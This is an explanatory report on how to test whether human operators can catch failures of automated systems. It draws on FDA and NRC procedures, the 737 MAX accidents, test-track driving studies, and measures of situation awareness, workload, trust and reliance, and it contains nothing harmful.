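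The minimum of 15 participants comes from an experiment by Faulkner (2003), in which 60 people with varying computer experience used the same software. Groups of 5 drawn from the 60 found 86% of the known problems on average, but one group found only 55%. Groups of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. The FDA acknowledges that this was one piece of software, that people differ in how likely they are to run into a given problem, and that some devices need more participants. It uses these tests to find design faults, not to estimate error rates, since 15 people would usually miss an error that only one user in a hundred makes.

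In August 2026, the FDA issued the current version of its guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), the first revision in ten years. Research Collective, a consultancy, reports that the FDA updated definitions and the documentation section and removed a model report outline, but left the overall process largely unchanged. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) confirms that manufacturers still have to test with representative users from each distinct group.

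A companion document from May 2026 tells manufacturers how much of this evidence to submit when they apply to sell a device. FDA officials explained it at a public meeting in July, recorded in the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). In one of their examples, a manufacturer improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the digestive tract, but does not change the display, users, training or labelling. The manufacturer then needs to submit only a conclusion and a short summary on human factors.

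This is a weakness for systems that people supervise, because even an update that reduces errors can shift the remaining ones to places doctors have learned not to check. The officials stressed that the category determines what a manufacturer submits, not how it should test. A careful manufacturer could still try the new algorithm with doctors who know the old one, but the FDA would not ordinarily expect to see the results.

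### The NRC's procedure for control rooms

The operators of a nuclear power plant hold licences, work in crews and retrain periodically, so a control room needs a different kind of test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out how its staff review such tests in NUREG-0711. Revision 3 dates from 2012, and applicants should confirm with the NRC that it still applies.

The final test, *integrated system validation*, checks whether the equipment, the procedures and the people together can run the plant safely. Crews work through scenarios ranging from routine start-up to serious accidents, usually in a simulator that closely reproduces the control room. People who had no part in the design run the validation.

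The participants should be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers. As a group, they should resemble the plant's real operators in qualifications, experience and age, and the tests should take account of the smallest, usual and largest shifts. The NRC excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen because they are unusually good or experienced. It is right to exclude earlier participants because a test can change the people who take part. In Correa-Jullian and colleagues' simulator study, volunteers trusted automated driving significantly less after a single session of about 90 minutes.

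Participants receive training very similar to that of plant staff. They train until their performance is stable from one trial to the next, and the applicant checks this before the validation begins. They are not allowed to rehearse the scenarios chosen for the test. The applicant also tries out the whole procedure beforehand with other people, to find any problems with the test without using up participants.

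The FDA adds a delay after training so that participants forget some of what they learned, whereas the NRC has them practise until they stop improving. Each approach makes sense for its users, because a patient may need a device weeks after a single lesson, while a reactor crew practises regularly. But testing crews at the peak of their training cannot show how well a new control room works in its first weeks, or what happens to skills they seldom use. For an autonomous system that rarely needs help, it would be better to train participants until their performance is stable, test them, and also test a comparable group after a long period of routine monitoring.

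When a plant modernises its control room, habits that worked with the old controls can cause errors with the new ones. The NRC therefore wants the validation to cover such errors. Testing newly licensed operators who had never used the old controls would not reveal them.

If a plant has only a few crews, assigning scenarios at random could easily give one crew most of the hard ones. The NRC therefore advises the applicant to give each crew a similar mix of scenarios and to vary the order, so that the easy scenario does not always come first.

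Even suitable participants may behave differently in a test than they would in the plant. They may want the new control room to pass or fail, do what they think the evaluators want, or try harder because someone is watching. Standard instructions reduce these effects but cannot remove them. The NRC therefore wants applicants to allow a margin for error, because performance in the plant may vary more than it did in the simulator.

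### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before the 737 MAX entered service, Boeing relied on assumptions about how pilots would respond to a failure that it had not fully reproduced in tests. New software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. False readings from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on one flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

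MCAS worked by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing had assumed that if the stabiliser moved when it should not, pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it using a procedure they already knew. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in a September 2019 safety recommendation report and found that Boeing had simulated the unwanted stabiliser movement, but not the false sensor reading that could cause it. The pilots in the simulator therefore did not face the fault's other effects, including a shaking control column that warned of a stall and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews faced several of these at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

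The evening before the Indonesian crash, a different crew flying the same aircraft met the same fault, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely. If that crew had been the only participants in a test, the aircraft might have passed. But according to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

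The Safety Board recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require Boeing to reassess its assumptions about how pilots would respond to a failure, taking into account every alert the failure could produce. It recommended the same for other large passenger aircraft. It also asked the FAA to work with human-factors experts on better methods for checking such assumptions, and to make those methods part of certification.

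When the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required that MCAS compare two sensors and activate only once each time they indicate a steep angle, and that pilots complete simulator training that covers the system. The following month, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical controls without a pilot's command. The law also directed the FAA to make manufacturers use realistic pilot response times when they assess the safety of significant design changes. In 2024 the FAA revised its rules on safety assessments for large aircraft, mainly to deal with hidden equipment failures. Neither the law nor the revised rules set a minimum number of ordinary airline crews for testing pilots' responses, although the FDA sets a minimum number of users for testing medical devices.

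## Designing trials that show whether an operator can catch a failure

Boeing's simulator tests left out the alerts that a real sensor fault would have set off. To find out whether operators will catch a failure, an evaluator has to reproduce it accurately and present it to operators who aren't expecting it, but ordinary trials rarely do either.

In an ordinary trial, people use the system and the evaluator records what goes wrong. Suppose a self-steering car overlooks an obstacle once in 10,000 hours of driving (an invented figure). A 1,000-hour trial has less than a 10% chance of including such a failure, so it will probably record none and provide no evidence about whether drivers would have stepped in.

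An evaluator can stage a failure, but volunteers in a driving experiment suspect that something is coming, unlike someone commuting in their own car. The evaluator can also surprise each volunteer only once, because after the first failure they watch for the next.

Averaging over repeated failures hides the effect of surprise. Suppose participants miss 28% of first failures and 4% of later ones. If each participant faces eight failures, the average miss rate is 7% ((28 + 7 × 4) ÷ 8). Drivers in service may go years between failures, so 28% is the better forecast of their miss rate.

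Evaluators measure that figure with a *first-failure* design. Each participant runs the system for a while without any failures, then faces one unannounced, and the evaluator counts only the response to that failure.

Many experiments let participants practice before measuring their responses, sometimes for good reasons. Andersson and Othman (2026), in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, studied how 33 people supervised a robot ground vehicle using pictures from a drone. They gave everyone two practice takeover requests first, because earlier research had found that response times fall significantly after the first and second requests. This makes it easier to compare types of drone information, but it leaves out the slow first responses needed to predict how new operators will perform.

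### Thirty minutes on a test track

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three first-failure experiments with 106 drivers for Volvo Cars, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyzes two of the experiments in more detail, covering 76 of the drivers.

Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo on a test track near Gothenburg and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, which drove reliably for 30 minutes. The participant then approached a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag in the lane. Participants could first see the object from a crest, about 11 seconds before reaching it. The car in front then hid it until swerving out of the lane about 3 seconds before impact. The participant's car did not brake or give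 a warning.

The researchers had told participants to expect limitations, giving 16 of them written instructions and the other 60 classroom training. They explained that drivers had to supervise continuously, could steer or brake at any time, and would need to intervene for things like potholes and objects in the lane. During the drive, anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder.

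The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Of those who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, around half never steered, and none braked.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Did not have to | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Met the balloon car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
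| Met the garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| Reported high trust in the automation | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Reported medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Reported low trust | 26 | 0 |

Afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers have to understand that they need to act, and that they can watch the road without understanding this. Their reading is persuasive, partly because drivers hit the balloon car as often as the garbage bag, which suggests that they didn't hit the bag just because it seemed harmless.

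The evidence on trust is weaker than the table suggests. Participants rated their trust after the event, so those who crashed may have decided they had trusted the car as a way to explain the crash. For this reason, Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. They found that high-trust drivers began steering later, typically 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. They also cite a separate experiment in which high trust led to more collisions. Their paper uses the same drivers as the 2018 study, so it is not an independent replication.

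The experiment does not show whether a hands-on-wheel rule helps. The groups were so small that the results are compatible with the rule cutting the crash rate by about 17 percentage points or raising it by about 25. Pipkorn and colleagues report that the rule did not make drivers steer earlier, which is evidence against a large benefit for this kind of hazard.

### Choosing the failure and the moment

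Results from one kind of failure may not apply to another. Pipkorn and colleagues separate events in which the system prompts the driver from those in which the driver must notice the problem unaided. They distinguish two kinds of unprompted event: a declared limitation, such as an object the manual says the car may not detect, and a *silent failure*, in which the system stops working as intended and gives no sign of it. Safe-D (2021), a US transport research centre, called silent failures a research gap and ran a simulator experiment on them.

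Pipkorn and colleagues cite research in which a hands-on-wheel requirement, imposed on drivers who ignored attention reminders, helped them respond when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. A driver holding the wheel may feel the car drift, but the wheel gives no such cue about a garbage bag 60 metres ahead. An evaluator who tested only one of these failures would therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

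The failures in a trial should therefore come from the hazard analysis and, where possible, from recordings of real systems. For *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, researchers drove a Volkswagen and a Tesla along a winding country road with their assistance systems on, and recorded how the cars moved and what warnings they gave. They used the recordings to program a simulator in which the car left its lane in a bend and crossed into oncoming traffic. In a second scenario, it braked hard for no reason.

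A trial's results depend on how long the operator has to respond and when in the session the failure occurs. At 70 km/h, a car covers the last 60 metres in about 3 seconds. If Victor and colleagues had given participants one second, nearly all would probably have crashed, and with a clear view for 11 seconds, perhaps none would have. The researchers would have learned little about the drivers from either test. The evaluator should base the time available on the analysis of the operator's task and set the deadline for a successful response before anyone takes part.

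A failure in the first few minutes of a session tests people who are still wary of the machine, while a later one tests people who have relaxed. In *How Can I Trust You*, some of the 40 drivers experienced a failure near the start of a 15-minute drive and others near the end. In a longer programme, the evaluator should vary the timing so that participants cannot predict the failure from the time elapsed, and should not always put it in the last run of the day.

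These studies don't establish how long a system should run uneventfully before the test failure. Thirty minutes was long enough for a quarter of Victor and colleagues' drivers to become passive and crash, but it may not reproduce the habits of someone whose car has driven well for a year. An evaluator could randomly assign people to ten minutes, two hours, or three weeks of daily use before the failure. If people miss the failure more often after three weeks than after two hours, the two-hour test underestimates the miss rate for long-term users. The evaluator can also count needless interventions during the uneventful period.

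In a simulator, the evaluator can stage failures that would kill people on a road, repeat them exactly, and try dozens of variations. But participants know they cannot get hurt and may take more risks. A test track restores the motion and some of the fear, but not normal traffic. Pipkorn and colleagues, whose participants had a test leader sitting behind them, doubt that anyone could make their experiment much more realistic without endangering participants. It makes sense to explore many failures in the simulator, then repeat the most worrying one on a track with new people. If the share of participants who miss that failure differs widely between the simulator and the track, the evaluator should not trust the simulator's figures for the other failures.

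The briefing may be the easiest part of a trial to get wrong. Participants should hear what operators in service will hear about the system's limits, but not whether or when a failure will happen. Victor and colleagues trained participants thoroughly on the limits, whereas *How Can I Trust You* gave its participants no information about them, to see how drivers adapted unaided. Both choices are defensible, but the first study's results apply to owners who have learned the limits, and the second's to owners who have been told nothing. Participants also talk to each other, so the evaluator should ask them not to reveal how the trial ends.

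### How much of the job the machine does

Evaluators often have to choose between a machine that advises and one that acts. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) of 18 experiments that bear on this choice. Each experiment compared at least two *degrees of automation*. The stages of a task are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at any stage or takes on later stages. For example, software that only diagnoses a patient has a lower degree than software that also picks the treatment.

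Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated how closely the rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to +1 for identical ones. Performance tended to improve with the degree of automation while the automation worked (+0.51, from 16 experiments), but to worsen with it after the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to fall as the degree of automation rose. Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall farther.

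The pattern was stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90, in six experiments comparing machines that only analysed information with machines that also selected actions. Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern. The −0.90 should be treated with caution because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. In 14 of the 18 studies, the participants were students. Doing a task by hand after a breakdown is also a different skill from noticing a silent error.

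Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the predicted trade-off with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, and reported finding none. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study had too little statistical power to detect the effect reliably. They also criticised its measurements and thought Jamieson and Skraaning had played down the operators' own reports. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion.

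Victor and colleagues' drivers failed in a real car in roughly the way the laboratory work would suggest. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore seem to have gone too far when they argued, in an earlier exchange, that laboratory results cannot predict how people will perform with complex systems because these differ in kind from simple ones. But neither side gives an evaluator a figure she can use for a control room, so she has to test the candidate designs on her own operators. She has to compare the designs both in normal running and after a failure, because the one that does better in normal running may do worse after a failure.

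### Testing for meaningful human control

Drivers of partly automated cars remain legally responsible for what the car does, even when they do little of the driving. *Meaningful human control* is a standard meant to keep that responsibility fair. It has two conditions. The system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the relevant people, and it must be possible to trace responsibility for that behaviour to at least one person. Later authors derived four more practical properties:

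- The system has clear limits, moral as well as technical, on where it may operate, and some way of staying inside them.
- The person and the machine have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation.
- The person has enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
- Somebody who knows that she is responsible stands behind each of the machine's actions.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) set out six steps for testing a system against these properties and tried them with 24 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology.

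1. Find a situation in which the person and the automation may want different things. Their car overtook slower traffic on a two-way rural road, and in each automated run it steered towards a motorcyclist it had failed to detect.
2. Pick the properties that matter in that situation. They left out the first, because both of the systems they compared had the same operating limits.
3. Turn the properties into questions. After each run, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had sufficient control and whether the car had understood their intentions.
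4. Choose objective measures and predict how each relates to the ratings. They used reaction time, how hard the driver and the car steered against each other, how close the car came to a collision, and several others.
5. Run the experiment and analyse the results.
6. If necessary, revise the measures and questions in the light of what participants write in their own words afterwards.

One system used *haptic shared control*, in which the driver and the automation turned the wheel simultaneously and each could sense the other's force. The other used *traded control*, in which the automation steered alone until the driver applied enough force to the wheel, then stopped steering completely.

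Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster under shared control than under traded control, and stayed further from a collision. They also took over more often and needed less force. George and colleagues defined a reaction and a takeover somewhat differently for each system, so part of the difference may come from the definitions. Their version of traded control lacked the warnings and takeover requests that a commercial system might have.

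The ratings matched behaviour poorly. The data confirmed only one of 15 predicted links between a rating and a measurement, which was that drivers felt less understood the more they and the car steered against each other. Another link was significant in the opposite direction to the prediction, with drivers who reacted later reporting *more* control. With 15 tests, a result that strong (p = 0.014) could easily be chance. If it is real, it is a reason not to rely on what operators say about their own control. George and colleagues say that feeling in control does not prove that a person is in control.

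Their experiment cannot show how drivers handle a first failure. They told participants that the automation might cause collisions and that they had to intervene, and then staged a failure in all eight automated runs, each lasting less than two minutes. This suited their purpose of trying out a method on a small group of students and researchers. An evaluator who adopts the six steps should add a long uneventful drive with one unannounced failure before the repeated runs, and analyse that drive separately.

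### When to bring people into the test programme

Engineers often finish the machine before they test it with people, and by then a confusing handover of control is expensive to change. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, propose using human-in-the-loop test beds at more than one point in development.

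In their main test sequence, engineers run the software in increasingly realistic conditions. They start with simple simulations, move to detailed ones, then run the software on the spacecraft's own processor and connect it to real sensors and motors. Where useful, they also use robots to imitate the spacecraft's movement before the flight test. The software's decisions change what happens next at every stage, so engineers test its behaviour as well as whether the code runs.

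While the system is a prototype, operators use a test bed to try out displays, ways of limiting what the machine may do, and ways of passing tasks between person and machine. Engineers measure the operators' workload and situation awareness and change the design accordingly. Once the system is mature, operators train in the same test bed to learn what the machine normally does and where it stops being reliable.

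Hobbs and colleagues demonstrated the main test sequence with a small satellite whose software had learned to keep a sensor on target while avoiding the Sun. Before the test in orbit, they ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with flight hardware. The processor tests revealed a calculation error and showed that the software was sending commands too often. The paper reports no human-in-the-loop trials of this satellite, so the case supports the engineering stages but does not test the proposal about operators.

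One event from the flight would make a good human-in-the-loop trial. About 1,250 seconds in, the satellite turned too far from its target to meet its pointing requirement because the Sun was getting close. This was the correct response, but an operator could have mistaken it for a fault and intervened. A separate monitoring program, trained on simulations, had begun predicting the loss of pointing at around 900 seconds. An evaluator could show operators this event and a real pointing failure, with and without the monitor's prediction, and test whether they can tell the two apart in the 350 seconds available.

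If the same test bed is used for both design and training, the evaluator needs to set aside some operators and at least one realistic failure at the start, so that the final test can present operators with a failure they haven't seen.

### How many participants

Suppose 15 people take part in a first-failure test, the minimum the FDA sets for each user group in a different kind of test, and all of them catch the failure. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that *n* participants all catch it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

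*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 15 participants, this gives about 18%. If operators in service missed 18% of failures, a test of this size would still record no misses one time in 20.

| Participants, none of whom miss | Highest true miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A test with 15 participants can expose a bad design, but it is far too small to show that a design is safe. If the true miss rate were the 28% that Victor and colleagues observed, the chance that all 15 would catch the failure would be less than 1%.

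If operators miss only 1% of failures, the chance that all 59 participants catch the failure is about 55%, so a good system would fail the test nearly half the time. To allow one miss and still support a miss rate below 5%, an evaluator needs 93 participants and must choose that number in advance. If she starts with 59, sees one miss and then recruits 34 more, she has given the system two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

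The calculation assumes that participants are a random sample of the people who will operate the system, that each gives one response, and that no participant's result affects another's. It also assumes that the evaluator can tell a catch from a miss and that the staged failure is as hard to notice as the real one. Volunteers from a university car park violate the first assumption, and recruiting more of them doesn't fix this. The result applies only to the failure tested, under the test conditions.

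Comparing two designs takes even more participants. An evaluator needs about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the miss rate from 28% to 14% at the usual 5% significance level.

Giving 15 people four failures each saves money, but it provides weaker evidence than testing 60 people once each, because later failures are less surprising and responses from the same person tend to be alike. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one operator in ten never notices a particular failure and the other nine always do, so the true miss rate is 10%. The chance that 60 separate people would all catch it is about 0.2%. With 15 people tested four times each, the chance of 60 catches is about 21%, because it requires only that none of the 15 is an operator who misses the failure. The formula would then put the miss rate below 5% when it is actually 10%.

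Repeated trials are still worth running after the first failure. They show how quickly people learn, and they let the evaluator compare two displays using the same participants, which takes fewer people than comparing separate groups. They can also cover several kinds of failure, if the evaluator rotates the order so that each kind comes first for an equal share of participants. But only each participant's first response counts towards the calculation above, so an evaluator who needs 59 first responses to each of four kinds of failure has to recruit 236 people.

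## Measuring what operators understand, notice and rely on

A first-failure test records whether a participant caught the failure, but not why she missed it. She may not have known that the system could fail in that way, known but not noticed the failure, or noticed it and trusted the system to deal with it. Each cause needs a different remedy, so evaluators try to measure understanding, situation awareness, workload, trust and reliance separately, although an operator can score well on any of the instruments they use and still miss the next failure.

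### Understanding

The most direct way to test an operator's mental model is to ask for predictions. The evaluator shows the operator a situation, stops before the system responds, and asks what the system will do next. For the self-steering car, the evaluator might play 40 short videos of motorway driving and ask after each one whether the car will keep steering for the next ten seconds.

The total score is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose the car loses its lane in 4 of the 40 videos. A driver who always answers that the car will keep steering gets 36 right, or 90%, without any idea of when it fails. A driver who predicts all four failures but wrongly expects four more also scores 90%. The evaluator should include more failures than drivers would encounter on the road, and score them separately from the normal cases.

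The question also prompts a driver to consider that the car might stop steering, and nobody prompts her when she is driving to work. Even a driver who answers correctly may not act on what she knows, as the crashes in Victor and colleagues' experiment showed.

Asking operators to rate their own understanding is quicker than testing it, but much less informative. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then had them write out how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain.

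### Situation awareness

Operators can answer prediction questions at a desk, but evaluators prefer to ask about situation awareness during the task because it concerns what an operator knows at a particular moment.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, evaluators stop a simulation at random moments, blank the displays and ask the operator questions drawn from a goal-directed task analysis. They might ask an air traffic controller which aircraft are in her sector, which have left their assigned routes, and which two will come too close if nobody acts. These questions test three levels of awareness, which are noticing, understanding and foreseeing. The evaluators check her answers against the simulator's record and score each level separately. Separate scores matter because automation may affect one level more than another. *Scientific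 Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes an experiment in which operators understood the situation less well with full automation than with partial automation or none.

In the *Situation Present Assessment Method* (SPAM), operators answer questions while the task continues and the displays stay on. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting, she accepts it when she has time, and the evaluator times her correct answers. The idea is that someone who knows where to find a fact is aware of the situation, even if she does not remember the fact itself.

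The same idea underlies the main objection to SAGAT, that blanking the displays turns it into a memory test. A controller who reads an aircraft's altitude off the screen whenever she needs it may do her job well and still be unable to recall it when the screen goes blank. In reply, Endsley reported in 1995 that people could answer for five or six minutes after a freeze without apparent forgetting. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) also found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time.

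This is a good answer to the charge that SAGAT merely picks out people with good memories, but it works less well against the point about the controller, who may have an excellent memory and still see no reason to memorise altitudes. The blank screen is a fair test for an operator who may have to take over within three seconds, because she will have no time to look things up.

SPAM lets operators put off a question until things are quiet, so it samples their awareness when they are least busy. In Endsley's review, 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload, while none of 11 studies found this for SAGAT. She also compared how often each method detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, such as one between two displays. SAGAT did so in 94% of the studies that used it as intended, and SPAM in 64%. These percentages probably overstate how sensitive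 both methods are, since researchers are less likely to publish a study that found nothing. A null result also counts against the method, even though the theory may have been wrong.

Questions of either kind can spoil a first-failure test. If an evaluator asks a driver whether the lane markings are fading, the driver will start watching the markings. It is safer to question different participants or to wait until after the failure.

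Testers cannot pause a live military exercise, and Green and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that advises the US Defense Department, say they mostly use questionnaires instead. The best known is the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which operators rate their own understanding, the demands on their attention and how much attention they had available. Operators cannot report what they failed to notice, and those who have just done well may rate their awareness higher than it was. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found that most studies comparing SART with question-based methods showed no significant correlation between them.

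Observers can rate operators, but they see only behaviour, and their ratings have to agree with each other. Eye tracking runs continuously without interrupting the operator, but it mainly shows where operators looked, not whether they understood what they saw.

For live exercises, Green and colleagues suggest running short simulator missions alongside the main test, where evaluators can ask questions. They also propose another method, which they stress nobody has validated. Commanders already tell their units which facts they most need, known as essential elements of information, and units report back. If testers know there were 50 such facts to find, they can count how many the unit reported, how many reports were right and how long they took. This would not interrupt anyone, but it would give a low score to a crew that knew something and was too busy to report it.

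### Whether awareness scores predict performance

Endsley's review also concluded that SAGAT and SPAM scores predict how well people perform, with average correlations of 0.46 and 0.41 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticized her for giving a paper full marks if at least one of its correlations was statistically significant, however many were not, and for averaging only the correlations that were significant or nearly so.

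Both choices push the result upwards. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation were 0.29, each would have a 41% chance of being significant. The chance that at least one of three is significant, treating them as independent, is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 79%

so most papers would get full marks even though most individual tests would fail. The average has a built-in floor too. With 24 participants, a correlation below about 0.27 cannot reach even the looser standard, so Endsley's method would leave it out. When Bakdash and colleagues put back all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers, the overall average fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

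Endsley defended her method of measuring situation awareness (SA) by arguing that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures." This is true; a pilot's awareness of the weather, for example, need not predict the pilot's aim. But researchers have to decide which kinds of SA are relevant to which performance measures before they see the results. If they count SA as relevant only where the results are statistically significant, hardly any evidence could count against the theory.

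*The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash and five co-authors, 2022) used a wider search and found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance, across 678 results from 77 papers. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 gives an operator in the top half for awareness about a 58% chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, calls the association moderate. The relationship may also be nonlinear, as *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) found for teams of pilots.

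An evaluator should not pass a system on the basis of its operators' high awareness scores. The individual answers are more useful than the total score. For example, if most operators who missed a failure also could not say which mode the system was in, the mode display is a good first thing to check.

### Workload

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a 2021 IDA briefing by Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, defines workload as the portion of an operator's physical or mental resources that a task requires. Workload is usually measured with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates it from 0 to 100 on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well she thinks she did. In the original version, she also picks the factor in each of the 15 possible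 pairs that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks a factor becomes its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings. Many evaluators skip the weights and take a plain average.

Averaging an operator's six workload ratings can hide very high ones. An operator who rates mental demand and time pressure at 80, effort and frustration at 60, and the other two at 10 has the same average as one who rates all six at 50. The first operator may have no attention to spare for a failure. A single set of ratings also covers the whole session, which for someone supervising an autonomous system might include 59 quiet minutes and one minute of struggling with a failure. Evaluators should ask for separate ratings of the quiet period and the failure.

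Quiet monitoring does not necessarily produce a low workload score on NASA-TLX. In a 2008 review, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews reported that people find long, uneventful watching demanding and stressful. An operator who does report low workload may be coping easily or may have stopped checking. Evaluators can't tell which from the score alone, but they can tell from her record of catching staged errors.

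### Trust

In 2000 Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the now-standard questionnaire on trust in automation, usually called the Jian scale. Operators rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive, and seven express trust, for example that it is dependable. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Heather Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, has nine statements, rated on the same seven-point scale. Four cover whether the operator understands the system, including its limitations, and five cover whether the system performs well.

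TOAST can identify an operator who rates a system's performance highly but admits that she does not understand it, whereas a single trust score would not. Its understanding items are still self-ratings, and Rozenblit and Keil showed that people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work.

Neither questionnaire measures whether trust is calibrated, because a score of 6 out of 7 can be too high for one system and too low for another. Suppose a driver gives her car a 6 on a dry motorway and a 6 in fog, where it fails ten times as often. Her average seems acceptable, but her trust has not changed with the conditions. To measure calibration, the evaluator has to ask about each condition separately and compare the answers with the system's measured reliability in that condition.

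Trust scores are also an uncertain guide to behaviour. Wojton and colleagues follow Lee and See in treating trust as an attitude, and list reliance separately, as part of performance. A person may distrust a system and use it anyway because she is too busy to do the work herself. An evaluator who wants to predict behaviour should give the trust questionnaire before the system fails, and preferably some time before, because asking people whether the system is deceptive might make them suspicious.

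### Reliance as a detection problem

Reliance is easier to observe than trust because the operator accepts or rejects each of the system's outputs, such as a diagnosis or a proposed route, and the evaluator knows whether the output was right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s and 1960s, provides separate measures of how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and how readily they reject outputs in general.

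The calculation needs two proportions. *H* is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects, and *F* is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

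The better an operator tells correct outputs from wrong ones, the higher her *d′*. If it is 0, she rejects both at the same rate, so her checking adds nothing. Her *c* is positive if she tends to accept outputs and negative if she tends to reject them.

Suppose an evaluator gives an operator 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, before and after a training course.

| Invented results | Before training | After training |
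|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, out of 20 | 12 (*H* = 0.6) | 16 (*H* = 0.8) |
| Correct outputs rejected, out of 80 | 8 (*F* = 0.1) | 24 (*F* = 0.3) |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.53 | 1.37 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.51 | −0.16 |

The operator now catches 80% of errors instead of 60%, but only because she rejects more of all outputs, correct ones included. She is no better at recognising errors. If she had kept her original sensitivity and become more suspicious, she could have caught the same 16 of the 20 errors while rejecting about 20 correct outputs instead of 24. An evaluator who reports only the rise in errors caught makes the course look like a success.

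With only 20 wrong outputs in each test, the 0.17 fall in *d′* has a standard error of about 0.5. It could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that the course made her worse. The change in *c* is 0.67, with a standard error of about 0.25, and is much harder to attribute to chance.

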